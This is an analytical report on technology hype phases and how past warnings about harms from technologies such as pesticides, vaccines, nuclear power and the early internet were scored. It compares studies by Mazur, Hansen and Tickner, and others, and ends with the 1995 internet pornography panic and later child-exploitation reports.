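# What past technology hype cycles predicted about later harms

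## What a hype phase is and how to score a predicted harm

A hype phase is the period when public expectations of a technology run far ahead of its proven use. Often before many people use the technology, promoters describe the problems it will solve and the money it will make, newspapers repeat the claims, and other people describe what could go wrong. The internet went through a hype phase in the late 1990s, and gene therapy, nanotechnology and cryptocurrency have had them too. Several of these technologies later did serious harm, including some that people had warned about and some that almost nobody had expected.

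Legislators who write rules for a young technology, as many now do for artificial intelligence, have to rely mostly on forecasts. One of the few ways to judge how far to trust those forecasts is to check how older ones turned out. This takes some care, because people disagree about when hype phases happen and what counts as a warning coming true.

### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known model of hype is a curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology research and consulting firm Gartner, drew in a 1995 report, "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle". Gartner publishes new versions every year. David Gerard, a system administrator and cryptocurrency critic, traces both the curve and the phrase "hype phase" to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick had noticed that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is of any use to a company's computing department.

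Gartner's curve plots how visible a technology is as it matures. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, set out its five stages:

1. Technology Trigger (Gartner now calls it the Innovation Trigger). A breakthrough, a public demonstration or even a press release starts the publicity. Usually nobody can buy a working product yet.
2. Peak of Inflated Expectations. Start-ups crowd in and use the publicity as marketing. A few adventurous companies run pilots, the first products run into their limits, and the press starts to report problems.
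3. Trough of Disillusionment. The products disappoint, most of the press moves on, and suppliers merge or close.
4. Slope of Enlightenment. Second- and third-generation products appear and companies learn what the technology is good for. At the start of the slope, often far fewer than 5 percent of potential customers have adopted it.
5. Plateau of Productivity. Mainstream adoption takes off, typically once about 30 percent of the intended audience has the technology.

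Linden and Fenn expected a normal technology to take five to eight years to go through the hype cycle. Fast ones take two to four years and may skip the peak and trough, as text messaging did. Slow ones, in which they included the internet and nanotechnology, may take one or two decades.

According to Linden and Fenn, hype usually peaks when a technology has almost no adoption in the marketplace. A harm that needs millions of users cannot have happened by then, so a warning made at the peak is nearly always a forecast, based on little besides prototypes and older technologies. Their model doesn't help with such forecasts because it tracks a buyer's risk of wasting money on something immature or waiting too long, not harm to people who never bought the product.

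### Whether technologies follow the curve

Linden and Fenn thought that most technologies follow the curve because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology". Later evidence mostly contradicts this. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for the pattern and found inconsistencies. They proposed looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older life-cycle models, without necessarily keeping the hype cycle. *Sora is Incredible and Scary* (2024), a paper on OpenAI's video generator, cites their work and says that a technology may have several peaks and troughs and may fit no hype cycle at all.

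In August 2024, The Economist traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth move from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. Of those that reach despondency, six in ten never recover. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, only about half of them ever had such a slump, since the four in ten that recover from it make up a fifth of the set. Many technologies spread without a slump.

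Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed two decades of Gartner's hype cycle charts in an article that Machine Learning Times later reprinted as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The first chart, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, now commonplace, and "emergent computing", now forgotten. Speech recognition looked nearly ready and then took decades. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, wrote that Gartner's placements had held up "not that well." Mullany came to believe that the median technology does not follow the cycle. He argued that people think it does because they remember the technologies that survived and unconsciously improve their memory of their own predictions. Both habits also distort memories of old warnings, so it is better to work from documents written at the time.

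Gerard objects that cryptocurrency promoters cite the chart in every slump as proof that recovery must follow, when they have no evidence that it will. By The Economist's figures, recovery is less likely than not. Gartner's analysts have been more careful than the promoters. In 2003 Linden and Fenn listed "extinct" technologies that never reach the plateau, "ghosts" that work but interest too few buyers, and "phoenixes" such as artificial intelligence that cycle between enthusiasm and disappointment. A speaker in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* also acknowledges that some technologies enter the trough and never leave.

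A deeper fault is that the hype cycle curve joins two different quantities in a single line. Linden and Fenn explain that media talk drives the first rise, while performance and adoption drive the second. Gerard makes the same objection, that past the trough the curve follows only the technologies that turned out to work. This weakens the hype cycle as a forecast of success, but it matters much less for the idea of a hype phase, which needs only the first half of the curve, where talk about a technology grows faster than its use.

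### What hype does

Sociologists of expectations study the effects of promises, whether or not the promises come true. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argued that many ventures in science and technology depend on promise for their momentum. Ventures depend on it most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown that the product is useful and investors have to keep paying. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, observed that as a field matures, its early hype often proves vastly out of proportion to the results. By then, the hype has already influenced where money and attention go.

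*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines hype as exaggerated talk meant to persuade people that a technological change is desirable and inevitable, and adds that hype always benefits some people at the expense of others. The claim of inevitability matters because someone who believes that a technology is bound to arrive has less reason to ask whether to allow it.

Promises can also lead to earlier regulation. Linden and Fenn pointed out that digital signatures could not spread without regulation and standard business applications. Promoters of such a technology have to persuade lawmakers before they can show it in use.

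The chart itself has become part of how hype works. In *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams (2026) interviewed Fenn, who remembered the original as "an adopter beware type of message". Their chapter *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* describes how the chart's use changed. Companies began trying to exploit hype, for instance by buying a technology just as it leaves the trough, ahead of their competitors. Suppliers learned to shape their claims to suit the analysts who would judge them.

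Like optimistic forecasts, frightening ones can draw press coverage, research grants and legislation before anyone has come to harm. Nik Brown, writing about biotechnology, described being thrown between "hype and disappointment, awe and loathing", and called some of the futures associated with the field overstated. Some critics repeat promoters' exaggerated claims but present them as dangers instead of benefits, a habit that the technology scholar Lee Vinsel named criti-hype. Warnings are also hard to score because they can change the outcomes they predict.

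### Whose prediction it was

Promoters, journalists, researchers, officials and critics talk about a technology at the same time, with different knowledge and different things to gain. They never make one shared prediction, though writers often refer to "the discourse" as though they did.

Promoters have the most detailed plans and the least reason to dwell on what could go wrong. According to Linden and Fenn, journalists do the most to inflate expectations and then turn negative once the first products fail, so their early bad news tends to be about products not working rather than causing harm. Researchers are the most likely to understand how a technology could cause harm, though their funding may depend on the same expectations. Officials speak later and more cautiously, but they can act on what they say. Critics, such as campaigners, lawyers, trade unions and the occasional dissenting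 engineer, raise the widest range of concerns and have the least access to the technology.

So many people comment on a technology during a hype phase that, if any remark counts, someone will have predicted nearly every later harm. But a member of parliament at the time could not have picked that remark out from a hundred others. To be scored, a warning therefore needs a named speaker, a date and the actual words, and preferably some evidence of how many people heard it.

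### Five outcomes

An early warning is a public claim, made during the hype phase, that a technology will cause a stated harm. Comparing such claims with later events gives five possible outcomes:

- A hit is an early warning whose harm later occurred.
- A miss is a serious harm that early discussion did not foresee.
- A false alarm is an early warning whose harm did not occur, and would not have occurred even if nobody had responded.
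- A prevented harm is a harm that did not occur because people acted on the warning.
- An undecided case is a warning that nobody can score yet, because time has not run out or because people still dispute the evidence.

Scoring a miss starts from a harm, while the other four categories start from a warning, so a scorer who reads only old warnings will never find a miss. For the same reason, precision (the share of warnings that proved true) and recall (the share of serious harms that someone warned of) are separate measures, and a period can do well on one and badly on the other.

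False alarms and prevented harms are the hardest pair to tell apart, because in both cases the harm didn't occur. Telling them apart requires knowing what people did after the warning, whether those measures could have prevented the harm, and how places that did little fared. If those places fared just as well, the warning looks more like a false alarm. Often no such comparison is available, and then the right verdict is "undecided".

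Vague wording also makes a prediction hard to score. A warning that a technology will "one day" ruin lives can never prove to be a false alarm, because the harm may still come. It therefore deserves little credit if the harm does occur.

### Five parts of a prediction

Even a precise warning contains at least five predictions: which area of life the harm will affect, how it will happen, who it will hurt, how large it will be, and when it will come. Each can be right while the others are wrong, so the warning as a whole is seldom simply right or wrong.

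An invented example is a front-door lock that opens when it recognises a face. At the height of the hype, a consumer group warns that within three years burglars will fool the locks with printed photographs and rob thousands of homeowners. Nobody changes the design, and the photograph trick turns out not to work. Six years later, reporters discover that landlords have been using the locks' entry records to build dishonest eviction cases against several thousand tenants.

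| Part | The warning | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of life | The home | The home | Right |
| Mechanism | Burglars fool the camera | Landlords misuse the entry records | Wrong |
| Victims | Homeowners | Tenants | Wrong |
| Size | Thousands | Several thousand | Right |
| Date | Within three years | After six years | Wrong |

This warning could count as a hit, since the locks did harm thousands of people in their homes, but a strict scorer would record a false alarm about photographs and a miss about evictions. Strict scoring is more useful to a legislator, because a law requiring locks to resist photographs would have allowed every one of these locks and protected no tenant. The warning still had some value because it identified the home as a place to watch, which a single "hit" or "miss" would not record.

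### When the hype phases ran

Dating a hype phase is easier in hindsight. The internet's hype phase has the clearest ending. Pollock and Williams, in *Hype, not noise*, treat the late-1990s dotcom boom as hype at its most unrestrained, and the New Statesman (2024) dates the crash to 10 March 2000. A week later, the New York Times reported that the Nasdaq, the technology-heavy stock index, had bounced back, but by October 2002 technology shares had lost almost 80 percent of their peak value.

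Crypto has had several hype phases. *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) reported that in August 2016 Gartner judged blockchain, the shared ledger technology beneath cryptocurrencies, to be fast approaching its peak of hype. Larger crypto booms followed.

Generative AI produces text, images and other material on request. In *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, Goldman (2024) recalled pitches for it piling up from the late summer of 2022. Gartner's analysts judged in June 2024 that it had passed its peak of hype, according to 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*. They were considering that year's business returns, and AI systems have improved so much since then that June 2024 is a poor end date for the hype phase.

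The other technologies have no such markers, so the table uses well-known public events as rough boundaries, which could arguably be a few years earlier or later.

| Technology | Hype phase | Events near the start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | 1973–1980 | First gene-splicing experiments; stock-market listing of the biotechnology company Genentech |
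| Gene therapy | 1990–1999 | First approved US trial; death of a trial volunteer |
| Genetic tests | 1990–2003 | Launch and completion of the Human Genome Project |
| Genetically modified crops | 1994–1999 | First modified tomato on sale in the US; European halt on new approvals |
| Internet | 1995–2000 | Stock-market listing of the browser company Netscape; dotcom crash |
| Y2K bug (software that stored years as two digits) | None of its own | Warnings through the 1990s, with a fixed deadline of 1 January 2000 |
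| Nanotechnology | 2000 to the late 2000s | Launch of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative; no sharp end |
| Social media | 2004–2012 | Launch of Facebook; its stock-market listing |
| Crypto | 2013–2022, in waves | Bitcoin's first rise above $1,000; collapse of the exchange FTX |
| Artificial intelligence | Since 2022, after earlier waves | Release of ChatGPT; no agreed end |

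## How often past warnings about technology proved right

Several researchers have counted how many old warnings and forecasts came true, covering health scares, allegedly needless regulations and predictions of new inventions. The share that proved right ranges from about one in seven to almost nine in ten, depending on how they chose and judged their cases. None of them selected cases for coming from a hype phase, so the results bear on hype phases only indirectly.

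### Precision and recall

Both measures are fractions with the hits on top:

- precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)
- recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

Prevented harms count as hits here, because the warning was correct and only the response stopped the harm. Both fractions exclude undecided cases. When many cases are undecided, it is better to give precision as a range, with one end assuming that every undecided warning was true and the other that every one was false.

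Suppose a historian collects 40 famous warnings, of which 30 came true. Precision, the share of warnings that came true, is 30 ÷ 40, or 75 percent. Recall, the share of serious harms that someone warned about, also depends on how many harms arrived without warning. If there were 10, recall is 30 ÷ 40, or 75 percent. If there were 90, it is 30 ÷ 120, or 25 percent. The collection doesn't show which figure is right because it leaves out harms that no one warned about. Measuring recall takes a separate list of serious harms, compiled without regard to whether anyone had foreseen them, and then a search of older documents for warnings about each one.

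Famous warnings are a poor guide to how often warnings prove right. People remember warnings about asbestos because asbestos went on to kill people, and they forget most warnings about things that turned out to be harmless. A collection of famous warnings will therefore usually overstate the share that proved right, while writers who collect scares to mock them understate it.

### Mazur's 31 health warnings

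The sociologist Allan Mazur avoided part of this problem by using someone else's list. Edward Lawless's *Technology and Social Shock* (1977) described a series of public controversies about technology. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Mazur took 31 health warnings from Lawless's cases, dating from 1948 to 1971, and judged them with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. The notice for his seminar on the book, RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), lists asbestos, thalidomide, DDT, oral contraceptives, the sweetener cyclamate and the flavouring MSG among the cases.

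Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, a precision of 58 percent. He counted a warning as valid if the threat to health was real, so the 18 can include warnings about harms that were prevented as well as harms that occurred. The sample is so small that even if the 31 were drawn at random from all such warnings, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 41 to 74 percent.

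Whether 58 percent is good depends on how burdensome the response is. Over one five-year period, roughly 26 percent of US tornado warnings proved correct. Forecasters still issue them because an hour in the basement is much better than being caught in the open. Taking a useful drug off the market for ten years is a far greater burden, and 58 percent might not be enough to justify it.

Mazur also asked whether people at the time could have told the valid warnings from the mistaken ones. J. W. Anderson describes two differences Mazur found in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources*, the magazine of the think tank that published the book. Valid warnings more often reached the press through ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, and less often through a government official or a citizens' group. They were also more likely to appear when the news was not already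 full of other health scares.

Warnings from conventional science were true more than twice as often as warnings from officials or citizen advocates. Overall, 58 percent of warnings were true, so if the two groups were about the same size, more than 77 percent of the scientific warnings and less than 39 percent of the others would have been true.

These marks probably work less well than they appear to. Mazur found them in the same 31 cases he would need to test them on, and a pattern fitted to 31 cases usually weakens when applied to new ones. Anderson also points out that the best-known case, Rachel Carson's warning about DDT and other pesticides in *Silent Spring* (1962), breaks both rules. A reader who applied Mazur's marks in 1962 would have doubted Carson, because she had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen, and because her readers had recently lived through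 a mistaken scare about weedkiller on cranberries and a justified one about thalidomide.

The wording of a warning also does little to show whether it will prove right. *Why Do We Worry About Trace Poisons?* (Mazur, 1996) compared two American protest movements of the 1950s, a mainly left-wing one against radioactive fallout from nuclear tests and a mainly right-wing one against adding fluoride to drinking water. Both worried most about cancer and objected that distant leaders were exposing whole populations, without their consent, to small doses of something known to be dangerous in large ones. Mazur thought their arguments were often interchangeable, but the evidence on the two dangers diverged. Radiation experts cut the permitted dose to about a third in 1956, as leukaemia rose among Japanese people exposed to the atomic bombs. By the 1990s, scientists had a stronger case for the safety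 of fluoridated water than when they first promoted it.

### Hype and the base rate

Mazur found that hyped warnings were no more and no less likely to be valid than warnings that got routine treatment. He called a warning hyped if its sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to get it more coverage.

The 58 percent is the base rate, the chance that a warning from the set is valid when nothing else is known about it. Knowing a feature of a warning changes that chance only if the feature occurs at different rates in valid and mistaken warnings.

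To get round numbers, imagine ten times as many warnings in the same proportions, so 180 valid and 130 mistaken. Suppose that promoters hype half of each group:

| | Valid | Mistaken | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyped | 90 | 65 | 90 ÷ 155 = 58 percent |
| Not hyped | 90 | 65 | 90 ÷ 155 = 58 percent |

If promoters hyped valid and mistaken warnings at the same rate, knowing that a warning was hyped would not change the estimated chance that it was valid. If they instead hyped 60 percent of the mistaken warnings and only 30 percent of the valid ones, the hyped group would contain 54 valid and 78 mistaken warnings. Only 41 percent of hyped warnings would then be valid, and hype would be a reason for doubt.

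Hype was therefore no reason for readers of the newspapers Mazur studied to dismiss a warning or to believe it. With 31 cases, though, Mazur could have detected only a large difference. If the true rates of valid warnings were 45 percent for hyped ones and 70 percent for the others, a sample of that size would usually not show a statistically significant difference. Mazur also studied hype about dangers, which is different from hype about technologies. A warning can get little attention while promoters are hyping a technology, and people can hype a danger in a technology that has been dull for decades, as tap water was.

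Lawless collected issues that had become public controversies, so his sample leaves out warnings that no newspaper picked up, and nobody knows whether those were more or less accurate. Many of the warnings also concerned products already in wide use. Doctors warned about thalidomide, for example, after women who had taken it gave birth to children with malformed limbs. It is much easier to be right about a harm that has begun than about one that is years away, so 58 percent is probably too high for forecasts people make during a hype phase.

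### Eighty-eight alleged cases of needless regulation

The precautionary principle holds that regulators should act on a suspected serious risk before the evidence is complete. Critics say this leads to rules against dangers that don't exist. The European Environment Agency published two collections of case studies called *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. For the first, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precaution that had proved unnecessary, and received none they thought suitable.

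Hansen and Tickner compiled the second collection, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by searching the literature and relevant websites and interviewing experts. They found 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation. Most came from four books, Mazur's and three by writers who thought the public was too easily frightened. Hansen and Tickner then checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, or against national reviews and journal articles where no international review existed.

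The study counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if it passed two tests. Regulators must have acted to reduce a suspected risk, for example through a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. There must also now be "high confidence", defined as 67 percent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. Four of the 88 cases passed both.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Examples |
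|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain; second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones; the 1959 cranberry scare |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer; the MMR vaccine and autism |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | 7 | Nuclear power; hair dyes and cancer |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin; swine flu; food irradiation; Southern corn leaf blight |

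Mazur found 42 percent of warnings mistaken, while Hansen and Tickner accepted under 5 percent of their cases as false. These results are compatible because Mazur scored alarms, which require only a worried person and newspaper coverage. Hansen and Tickner scored regulations, which appear only after officials have examined the evidence, consulted the industry and often defended themselves in court. If this process weeds out some of the weaker alarms, regulations should be based on true warnings more often than newspaper stories are. Hansen and Tickner cite slow rule-making as one reason they found so few false positives.

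The undecided cases, 32 of the 88, account for much of the rest. Excluding these, the unregulated alarms, the trade-offs and the narrow definitions leaves 28 real risks and 4 false ones, a precision of 88 percent. With the undecided cases included, precision would range from 44 percent (28 of 64) if they all turned out to be harmless to 94 percent (60 of 64) if they all turned out to be real risks. Mazur's figure lies inside that range.

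### Testing the strict definition

Hansen and Tickner count an alarm as a false positive only if a regulator acted on it, which excludes some of the clearest false alarms. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested, from a study of 12 children, that the MMR vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, and ten of Wakefield's twelve co-authors later withdrew their support for the interpretation. Health agencies never stopped recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner classify the case as an unregulated alarm, even though vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell. This report counts it as a false alarm. Adding all 11 unregulated alarms to the four false positives would lower precision from 88 percent to 65 percent (28 of 43), close to Mazur's figure. That estimate is somewhat too low, because some of the 11 alarms were well founded, including the one about the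 Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

Hansen and Tickner's standard of proof favours the people who gave the warning. Showing that something is harmless is usually harder than showing that it is harmful, especially when a disease takes decades to develop. They note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" class. If a warning counts as mistaken only when there is high confidence of no harm, a mistaken warning can stay undecided almost indefinitely. Hansen and Tickner classed the cranberry scare as unsettled more than fifty years after it happened, whereas Mazur had counted it as mistaken.

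In one respect, Hansen and Tickner were stricter than their own definition of a false warning, which refers to the risk that regulators "originally suspected". They declined to count seven cases as false because the activity posed some other risk. Their main example is nuclear power, where critics of the US halt in construction cite a British study that found no extra leukaemia among children living near power stations. Hansen and Tickner reply that reactor accidents are a real possibility, and also mention radioactive waste and the cost of the electricity. The accidents are a fair answer because people did fear them, but expensive electricity does not make a warning about cancer correct. Judging each warning by the harm the speaker named would probably make some of the seven false.

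Some warnings counted as false alarms may have helped prevent harm. In the late 1970s, US officials considered banning nitrites in cured meat because scientists had found that they can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. Nitrites also prevent botulism, so officials instead ordered lower levels and an added ingredient that blocks the reaction. Within a year, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the compounds. This looks more like a prevented harm than an unfounded scare, which is how it is described in one of the books that Hansen and Tickner drew on.

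Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They cite Mazur for seven of the alleged false positives in their table, and judged two of them, mercury in fish and MSG, to be real risks. If Mazur counted both as mistaken warnings, accepting Hansen and Tickner's verdicts on those two and on the cranberries would change his tally to 20 valid warnings, 10 mistaken and one undecided, and raise his precision from 58 to 67 percent.

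Only two of the four accepted cases, saccharin and food irradiation, involve a warning about a product or a technology. US officials required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism doesn't operate in people. The corn blight case was a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 in case the disease came back as badly as the year before.

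The false warning about swine flu in 1976 did the most damage. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu strain resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine, because vaccinated people were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, more often than others. By mid-December there were 107 reported cases, six of them fatal. The epidemic never came. A British trial and a study of monkeys had already suggested that the virus was mild. One adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, which would have done far less damage if the warning proved false.

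Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with cases where regulators failed to act on a real risk. Their data can't support that comparison, because the two kinds of case didn't come from a common pool. Their list of alleged false positives also came from people trying to prove that regulators overreact, some of whom had included the ozone layer and global warming. The small number of cases that held up is mainly evidence of how reliable those critics were. It suggests that good examples are harder to find than the critics' confidence implies, but it doesn't give the share of all regulations that were needless, since nobody knows how many needless rules went uncriticized.

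### Forecasts of inventions and forecasts of effects

Historians of forecasting have studied larger samples, though mostly of predictions about what engineers would build. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared 1,556 predictions by Americans with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

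Wise found that predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves. Warnings about harm are predictions about effects, so they are the harder kind of forecast. However, Wise studied effects in general, and harms may be easier or harder to foresee than benefits.

Wise also found that general technical knowledge was at best weakly related to the accuracy of predictions, and that knowledge of the specific field was not related to it at all. This seems to conflict with Mazur, who found that warnings from scientists were the most reliable. But Mazur's scientists were reporting research results, often about something already on the market, while Wise's experts were guessing about the future. During a hype phase there is seldom much research on harms, so an expert's warning is closer to the predictions Wise studied.

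The best-known modern test of technology forecasts uses *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel of eight experts to grade the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains that the experts rated each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and that Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average was 2 or better. About 45 of the 100 passed. The forecast of widespread business use of computers scored among the best, and the forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives scored among the worst.

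Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser concludes that they probably meant this literally, because they gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations odds of up to five to one, or 83 percent. He also notes that nobody polled other experts in 1967, so we can't tell whether 45 out of 100 was better than an informed person would have managed.

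Accuracy varied widely by field. Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, against less than about half in every other field. He attributed this to trends already visible in 1967, when computing was steadily becoming cheaper and more powerful, which forecasters could extrapolate. Warnings about harm can rarely rely on such a trend. Falling computer prices made it likely that businesses would use computers everywhere, but were little help in predicting how businesses would treat their customers. Similarly, the growth of the early internet was easier to foresee than the tracking of its users.

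In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, a US Army Research Laboratory study, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 that had appeared in five sources from the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments of these forecasts. Kott and Perconti rated overall accuracy as quite high, and here too it was much higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects.

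The study excluded every statement too vague to check, such as "growing role of information", and one perceptive report that named no target year. That is reasonable, but it means the result holds only for precise forecasts. The scoring was hard on forecasters because it ignored qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made". However, a forecast counted as correct if there was a working prototype or a product on sale in any advanced country, whether or not any army used it. The result therefore doesn't show how many of the technologies came into use, which a legislator worried about harm needs to know.

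Long-range forecasts are weakest on dates. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30 percent of the predicted interval, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2010 had to happen between 2004 and 2016. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 to 39 percent of the time, and longer ones only 14 percent. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late.

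It is uncertain whether forecasts become less accurate over longer ranges. In a follow-up for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology found that forecasts were more accurate than uninformed guesses at every range, including more than 20 years, and that no range did better than another. Muehlhauser, who commissioned that work, was not persuaded by its method of simulating uninformed guesses.

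Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from old forecasting exercises. Many forecasts are too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. He also criticised most writing on the subject for relying on anecdotes, with believers in forecasting listing the successes and sceptics the failures. Past warnings about a technology can be selected in the same way to make its early critics look wise or hysterical.

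### Harms that arrived without a warning

All of these researchers started from warnings or forecasts, so none of them could measure recall. The case studies in the first *Late lessons* collection concern things that did real damage, but all were cases where "early warnings existed but no preventive action was taken". Recall within the collection is therefore 100 percent, which cannot show recall for harms in general. Hansen and Tickner call these cases false negatives, meaning that regulators failed to act. In this report's terms they are hits that people ignored.

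Even a scorer who started from a neutral list of harms would have to decide how closely a warning must match a harm to count. Between 1917 and 1924, about 800 young women in New Jersey painted watch dials with radium paint, shaping their brushes with their tongues. Eighteen had died by 1931. Harrison Martland, who studied them, warned that ten micrograms of radium in the skeleton was enough to kill someone years later. His criticism singled out quacks who sold radioactive water as a cure for everything. He did not object to his colleagues' X-rays, which doctors went on using for complaints as minor as acne.

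In 1944 doctors used X-rays to shrink the infected tonsils of a boy named Allan Mazur, as they did with thousands of other children. Decades later, researchers found that the treatment caused thyroid cancer. Martland had warned in 1931 that small amounts of radiation could kill long afterwards. His warning predicted the children's cancers if read generously, but not if read strictly, because he named a different source of radiation and different victims.

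## The early internet: fears about content, and harms from tracking and weak security

The internet is a good test of how many harms people foresaw, because researchers have collected thousands of predictions from its early years. In 1995 the most prominent warning was about pornography, which anyone with a modem could view. Much of the later damage came from parts of the internet that ordinary users couldn't see. Websites made their money by tracking visitors, and the network had no reliable way to verify users' identities.

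### What people predicted between 1990 and 1995

Book and Frontani, in *Forecasting the Internet* (2002), borrowed their method from Ithiel de Sola Pool, an MIT political scientist who had collected 186 early predictions about the telephone. Pool found that the best forecasts came from people who considered the technology and its market together. With students at Elon University, Book and Frontani gathered 244 statements about the internet, most printed between 1993 and 1995. The statements came from the New York Times, Wired, other newspapers and magazines, and *Being Digital*, a 1995 book by Nicholas Negroponte of MIT.

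Very few of the statements concern the harms that followed. The appendix lists two under privacy, five under security and four under spam, for a total of 11 out of 244, or 4.5 percent. It has no heading for fraud. At least two more warnings about privacy appear under other headings, and counting those two would raise the share to 5.3 percent.

Book and Frontani suggest one reason is that early users thought of posting online as something like making a speech in a public park, so they hardly expected privacy. Book and Frontani's choice of publications probably mattered too. Most of the speakers in those publications had a stake in the internet and mainly described how people would use it.

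But the sample can't show what frightened the public. It has no heading for pornography, although the pornography scare was in 1995. Book and Frontani searched for words such as "predict" and "forecast", which would find visionaries more easily than reporters describing an existing danger.

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* is much larger. In 2003, 65 students collected more than 4,200 statements made by about 1,000 people from 1990 to 1995. The database's guide, *Understanding Search Fields in the Early '90s Predictions Database*, lists categories including privacy and surveillance, viruses and worms, pornography, and crime, fraud and terrorism, so someone raised each of these subjects. However, the guide gives no totals, and the students filed each statement under only one heading even if several applied. The database therefore shows that some people warned about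 fraud, but not how common those warnings were.

### The pornography panic of 1995

Early in 1995, Senator James Exon of Nebraska proposed the Communications Decency Act, which would make it a crime to send indecent material to children online. To persuade other senators, he showed them a blue binder of pictures taken from the internet. The Senate passed his proposal 84 to 16 on 14 June.

Time magazine then ran a cover story on "cyberporn", dated 3 July, with a picture of a horrified child at a keyboard. The story relied on a study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, which the student-edited Georgetown Law Journal was publishing. Rimm had analysed 917,410 files, most of them from adult bulletin boards, private dial-up services that customers paid to join. In a separate analysis of Usenet, the internet's discussion groups, he reported that 83.5 percent of the images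 in certain picture-sharing groups were pornographic. Senator Charles Grassley conflated the two findings and told the Senate that 83.5 percent of 900,000 images on the internet were pornographic.

Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, who taught marketing at Vanderbilt University, published a detailed rebuttal within days. Time's article reported that pornographic pictures made up about 3 percent of Usenet messages and that Usenet carried 11.5 percent of internet traffic, which puts those pictures at about a third of one percent of internet traffic. This estimate is rough because pictures take up more space than text, but even if Usenet had carried only pornography, that would have been just 11.5 percent of traffic. Time conceded within weeks that the study had serious problems.

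Congress passed the act anyway, and President Clinton signed it in February 1996 as part of a larger telecommunications law. In June 1997, in Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union, the Supreme Court struck down its bans on "indecent" and "patently offensive" material. The justices found the wording too vague and said the bans would have silenced a great deal of lawful speech between adults, because websites couldn't reliably check a visitor's age. They also accepted a lower court's finding that people seldom came across such material by accident.

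That finding soon looked doubtful. David Finkelhor and colleagues at the University of New Hampshire surveyed 1,501 internet users aged 10 to 17 in 1999 and 2000. In the previous year, a quarter had come across sexual pictures they did not want to see, and about 6 percent said the experience had seriously upset them. Exon was therefore right that children would see pornography online, even though the best-known number on his side was wrong.

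### What the panic got right about child exploitation

The internet also gave adults who wanted to abuse children a way to reach them, and this has turned out to be far more serious than accidental exposure to pornography. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the American charity that receives reports of suspected abuse from technology companies and the public. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files.

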